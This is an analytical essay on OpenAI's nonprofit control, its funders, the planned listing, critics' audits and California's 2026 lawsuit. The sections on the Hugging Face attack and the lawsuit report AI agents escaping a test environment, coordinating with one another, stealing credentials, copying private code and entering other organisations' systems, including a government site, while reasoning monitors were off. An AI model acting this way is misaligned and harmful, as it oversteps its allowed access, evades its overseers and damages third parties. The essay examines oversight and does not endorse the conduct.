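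OpenAI depends on a small number of funders. Nairametrics reports that Amazon committed $50 billion early in 2026, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. That $110 billion is 90 percent of what OpenAI had raised when the round closed in March. Amazon also sells cloud computing, and Nvidia sells AI chips. According to Journal du Net, Nvidia puts OpenAI's current and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing capacity. If the Foundation halted a major release and those companies disapproved, they could decline to join the next funding round, which would not require winning a shareholder vote.

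### What happened in November 2023

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit managed the whole business and could dismiss anyone, even though the nonprofit reportedly held about 2 percent of the equity. The board dismissed Altman, partly over safety concerns, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors considered suing the board, according to a Reuters report cited in Not For Private Gain. Altman returned within days.

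Stronger voting rights would not have helped the directors, who had not been outvoted. Most of what made OpenAI valuable was the knowledge and skill of people who could resign, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. If they had left, the nonprofit's board might have been left in control of very little, whereas a board that controls a factory still has the factory if the managers walk out. Hershey's trustees never faced this threat. They gave in to a court, a town and an attorney general who all wanted the trust to keep control, while OpenAI's directors were trying to use control against the people who worked for them.

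In a paper that Gioino describes, the law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter draw a broader lesson from the episode. They argue that "guardians", their term for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission, can harm both the investors and the mission. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there and in the territories Israel controls, which was the outcome the directors had tried to prevent.

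Fried thinks the same thing happened at OpenAI. The directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and he kept his job, so Fried believes their attempt to make OpenAI safer probably made it less safe. But it is hard to know how OpenAI would have developed if the board had done nothing. The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is also loose, because Unilever could grant a new licence over the directors' objections, while OpenAI's investors cannot appoint a director or sell the company without the Foundation. Fried and Reiter also have only three companies to study, one of which, Anthropic, had not yet faced a serious conflict.

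Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of investors can end its trust's power. He therefore expects the trustees to back down before a disagreement gets that far. This may well reassure investors, but an attorney general trying to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose has a reason to refuse any similar clause, because the Foundation would be least able to overrule the company when the most money was at stake.

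He also observes that OpenAI never chose its structure freely. It began as a nonprofit, then needed money, and each later structure was the best it could do under the constraints it already had. When Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left to start their own AI companies, neither gave anyone the power to override investors. Founders with a free choice may not think such a power is worth what they would give up for it, and a state that wants more AI companies under charitable control shouldn't expect many to adopt it voluntarily.

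### The delayed stock-market listing

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a public offering on 8 June 2026 without setting a date. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company said the listing might be some months away because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company." OpenAI later delayed the listing and turned to private investors for the November round. On 7 November, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would not list in 2026 at 97.6 percent, according to The Rio Times.

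The Foundation's rights come with the Class N stock, and nothing in the California Attorney General's memorandum ends them when the company lists. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still held the stock and that the company had not amended its certificate since the restructuring. But companies often reorganise their share classes before they list, and the draft OpenAI gave the regulator is not public. Not For Private Gain therefore asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive the listing.

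The company could weaken the Class N rights for a listing only if the Foundation agreed, and the Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice first. An ordinary public offering of shares without the right to vote on directors would not require that notice, however large the offering.

In July 2026, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets. According to Bracy, a coalition member, the letter urged the SEC to make OpenAI disclose every risk that its governance poses to investors and what each might cost them. She and Aguilar argue that the SEC should pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI makes these disclosures. They also worried about the timing, because the SEC had proposed to require less disclosure from highly valued companies.

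One cited risk is that the Foundation could sell its whole 26 percent stake and still choose the board. It would then have power over a company without sharing its losses. Investors have reason to dislike that, but the effect on the charity's purpose is less clear. A Foundation with no shares would lose no money by halting a profitable release, but would find it harder to protect its directors from removal.

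They also claim that OpenAI would be the first charity in its tax category to take a company it controls public. That may be true of the category, whose present name dates from 1954, but it would be wrong about charities in general, because Hershey sold shares to the public in 1927 while its trust was in control.

Full disclosure would help the Foundation in one respect, because shareholders who had been clearly warned before buying that it might put safety ahead of profit would have less reason to complain when it did. But the coalition's letter asks a federal regulator to treat nonprofit control as a danger to investors, even though the coalition wants the nonprofit to keep control. If the warnings lowered the share price, OpenAI would have a new argument for weakening the Foundation's rights.

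Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreements because its structure was making it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Anthropic's offering in November 2026 makes that request harder to justify, because investors paid $81.3 billion for shares in a company where a trust elects most of the board. OpenAI could reply that its investors cannot remove the Foundation, whereas Anthropic's can remove the trust.

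The attorneys general could still say no, and a company with a listing date to meet has little time for a court fight.

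## Whether preserved control is used

An attorney general who stops a charity from giving up control preserves a legal power, but the charity's board still decides whether to use it. Pennsylvania's attorneys general spent years after 2002 dealing with the Hershey trust board's conduct. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee has delayed some models, but there is no public evidence that it tried to prevent the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. California sued over that attack under laws that apply to any business.

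### Hershey's trustees after 2002

In the summer of 2002, the Pennsylvania attorney general's office agreed on reforms with the Hershey trust and school, including stricter rules on conflicts of interest. The next year, the office and the new board replaced that agreement with a looser one. The alumni association went to court to restore the original terms, but the state's Supreme Court ruled that it could not sue. An attorney general who relaxes an agreement with a charity may therefore face no legal challenge.

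In 2006 the trust spent $12 million on a golf course near the school, far more than its appraised value. The attorney general's office began investigating in 2010, after newspaper reports about the purchase, and closed the inquiry in 2013 without suing anyone. The trust accepted new rules on conflicts of interest and board members' pay. After a further dispute, a 2016 agreement limited board members to ten years of service, and several long-serving members left.

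Those inquiries were about the trustees' spending and conduct. A separate problem was that the trust used its control of the chocolate company to press for better returns. Pennsylvania had kept the trust in place as owner by going to court in 2002 to protect local jobs. In November 2007, the trust replaced most of the company's directors because it was unhappy with the company's results. The company was already closing plants and moving some production to Mexico.

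### The Foundation's board and staff

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to OpenAI Report Card, an October 2026 scorecard by campaigners who had written to Bonta about the board in May. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, as Not for Private Gain noted in its September audit.

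Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026 and does not sit on the company's. Zico Kolter, the chair of the SSC, is the only other Foundation-only director. Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second one about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI Report Card calls this the bare minimum and suggests it was a public-relations move during the uproar over Hugging Face. The timing does look convenient, but the requirement concerned which boards a director sits on, so the Foundation could have met it with someone who knew nothing about AI safety.

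Christiano and Kolter are only two of 11 directors, so they cannot outvote the rest. They would matter most if the Foundation had to decide whether to surrender its Class N stock and the directors who sit on both boards recused themselves because of the conflict of interest, leaving the two of them to decide alone.

Some directors also have money in companies that do business with OpenAI. OpenAI Report Card cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the 2025 agreements, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. The contract may have been a good one for OpenAI, but attorneys general are used to examining this kind of transaction at charities, and they could examine it without deciding how risky an AI model is.

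The Foundation also seems to lack staff to oversee the company. In early September 2026, Not for Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to this work, and the Foundation had no chief executive. It made its first full-time hires in March, mostly for grants and general operations. The SSC's members are part-time directors, so without staff they depend on the company to tell them what is going wrong. The 2025 agreements require the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, but a committee may not want to borrow investigators from the company it is investigating, and the Foundation has the money to hire its own.

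In the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." A charity can reasonably leave research to its subsidiary, but Taylor's description leaves out the Foundation committee's job under the 2025 agreements, which is to check the company's safety work.

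### The safety committee's record

The best evidence that the Foundation uses its control is Kolter's testimony at the same trial in May 2026. He said that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested" delays to models. At other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back. This testimony makes it harder to call the nonprofit's control "illusory", as Robert Weissman of Public Citizen did in 2025.

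OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee existed before the 2025 agreements, so some of the delays might have happened without them. The lack of pushback could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for short delays that mattered little to the company. A better test would be a long delay that the company strongly opposed. The nonprofit's board lost a conflict of that kind with the company's staff and investors in November 2023.

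The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, does not yet reflect the SSC's powers. Not for Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, so it mentions neither the Foundation's separate existence nor the SSC's power to stop a release. OpenAI had also intended to add safeguards to the framework before any model reached the "critical" level of capability, but it classed its Astra model as critical for hacking before doing so. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework, and it slowed some training in the meantime.

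### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate with each other, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI realised about a week later that its own models were responsible, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

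OpenAI's staff had several chances to act earlier. According to Not for Private Gain, a team noticed in May that agents from separate tests were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required." On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. The systems that normally monitor the models' reasoning were not running.

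These decisions concerned safety and security, where the company's directors may consider only the mission and the SSC has an approval right. But it is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes or asked it about resuming the tests. The committee's only known role is overseeing the investigation of the attack, which OpenAI has said it is doing.

If OpenAI's staff told the committee about the warning signs and the committee let the tests continue, the Foundation used its control badly, and an attorney general might ask whether it needs different directors. If the staff told the committee nothing, the same directors might do better with their own staff and a rule requiring the company to report every escape immediately.

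The attack also happened at a stage that the committee may not watch closely. Kolter described reviews before a model's release, but these agents did their damage during internal tests. The 2025 agreements cover model development as well as release, so the SSC has authority over testing. But a committee that meets mainly to approve releases could easily miss a dangerous test.

The earlier estimate that control is worth $50 billion was based on a 50 percent chance that the Foundation's directors would notice a dangerous decision. OpenAI's own employees took a week to connect the attack with their models, so the chance that a part-time committee would notice a dangerous test might be closer to 5 percent. With the other assumptions unchanged, control would be worth $5 billion. A capable staff that raised the chance back to 50 percent would add $45 billion in value and cost a tiny fraction of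 that.

### Weighing the critics' audits

In September 2026, Not for Private Gain rated OpenAI on each of the 20 commitments in the 2025 agreements.

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorney general; notice of major changes |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
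| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule; resources for the Foundation; majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain or too early to judge | 3 | Second Foundation-only director; annual report; independent board committees |

OpenAI seems to be keeping the largest group of commitments, but only in the sense that nobody has seen it break them. Outsiders cannot check, for example, whether the required meetings with Bonta's office take place. The ratings of potential noncompliance are also tentative. The Hugging Face attack casts doubt on whether the company puts safety first, but it does not prove that any director considered shareholders' interests, since careless people with no thought of profit could have made the same mistakes.

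Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the open items. Another, the company's first annual report on its mission, was due around late October 2026 and had not appeared by early September. Not for Private Gain asked the company to explain in the report which decisions count as "safety and security", when the SSC had intervened, what staff it had, and what it knew before the attack. Without those details, the company could meet the requirement to publish a report, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether the Foundation had used its control.

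OpenAI Report Card is harsher and less careful. It claims that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring, citing a reworded mission statement. Not for Private Gain, which has also criticised OpenAI for years, found that the mission in the agreements had not changed since then. The scorecard's stronger point is that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the attack. Companies sometimes move such work elsewhere, but a part-time committee has more to worry about when the company's own specialists are leaving.

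OpenAI's defence is mostly about how the company responded to the attack. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), spokesperson Drew Pusateri says OpenAI published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot" and asked California's governor for stronger safety rules, including independent audits. A company that only wanted to limit embarrassment would probably have disclosed less. But Pusateri's account describes the company's actions, so it does not answer the critics' complaint that the Foundation may be failing to supervise the company.

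### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court, which the 2025 memorandum names for disputes. But the caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances, and Bonta did not present the case as a dispute about the memorandum.

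The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the danger to internet users, businesses and public institutions outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

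In the opening paragraphs of the complaint, Bonta calls OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and says that AI developers must act safely "like any business." He does not mention the Foundation's charitable purpose or the 2025 agreements there. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws, so the state could have used it to raise a breach of charity law, but press accounts of the two claims describe only misleading statements, unauthorised access and unsafe testing.

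Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), this would mean setting up monitoring systems and secure places to test models. He also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation.

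The size of the penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack, each would owe $44 million. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Only the last penalty would be large for a company valued at more than a trillion dollars, so the orders about testing probably matter more.

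Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable assets, which Bonta's office is also supposed to protect. It would be odd for the state to punish lax supervision by taking money that the Foundation could spend on supervising the company better. A court could avoid this by imposing most of the penalties on the company, although the Foundation's shares would still lose some value.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. It had publicly reported 27 incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed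 his office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack. In reply, the state points to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics website.

The lawsuit doesn't seem to rely on the 2025 agreements, under which Bonta meets regularly with OpenAI. Either those meetings did not give him the information he wanted, or he preferred to demand it with a subpoena. The meetings let him ask questions, but they do not guarantee that he will get documents.

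### Protecting safety without charity law

Bonta's main accusation is that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. Doing so is not in itself illegal at most companies, but OpenAI directors who did it would break the mission-only rule, which Not for Private Gain considers the most important concession the attorneys general won. The attack would therefore seem a natural occasion to use charity law against the Foundation.

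The state had practical reasons to choose other laws. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, it would need evidence of the directors' reasons, and employees may have decided to resume the tests without consulting the directors. The company is not a party to the memorandum, which sets no penalties. With a nuisance claim, the state can focus on whether the testing was dangerous and ask a judge to order changes to it. A case based on the 2025 agreements would also have raised awkward questions about why Bonta's own deal had failed to prevent the attack. These reasons don't show that Bonta thought a charity-law claim would lose.

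Florida had already taken a similar route in June 2026, when it sued over ChatGPT with claims that included public nuisance and negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general, whose predecessor had stopped the Hershey sale, joined other states in telling OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show they were safe. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, cites consumer-protection and data-privacy laws that OpenAI may have broken.

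A state can use these laws without showing that charitable control serves any purpose. It could bring the same claims if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock. It could also bring them against competitors that no charity controls, such as Anthropic and Meta, whose models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Because of that breadth, OpenAI's main public reply is that the state has singled it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab." This reply is more reasonable here than in a charity-law case, where it would be weak because the Foundation accepted duties that OpenAI's competitors do not have. California's best answer is that the Hugging Face attack was worse than the other known incidents. Not for Private Gain says it arguably was. A court could also find OpenAI's testing unlawful even if its competitors were just as careless.

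Direct regulation also has gaps. California's AI safety law, SB 53, can penalise a company for breaking its own published safety framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for SB 53, which Not for Private Gain describes as weaker than the Preparedness Framework. The SB 53 framework largely covers models released to outsiders, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from internal tests.

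A lawsuit is also slow, and this one came four months after the attack. The SSC can require safeguards before anyone outside OpenAI has been harmed, without having to prove its case to a judge. A state would therefore lose a useful check on OpenAI if the Foundation gave up control, provided that the SSC knew about dangerous tests and was willing to stop them.

The case against the Foundation may show whether it used its control. A parent organisation is not ordinarily liable for everything its subsidiary does, so California will probably have to show what the Foundation itself did or failed to do. The Foundation could answer that it had no part in the tests, but that would be an embarrassing defence for a charity whose committee is supposed to oversee them. If it claims to have supervised the tests closely, it will have to explain why they continued.

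Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. That evidence could also help an attorney general bring a charity-law case later. Bonta repeated his accusation on 22 November, writing in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*). If the two sides settle before trial, the public may never learn what the Foundation knew.
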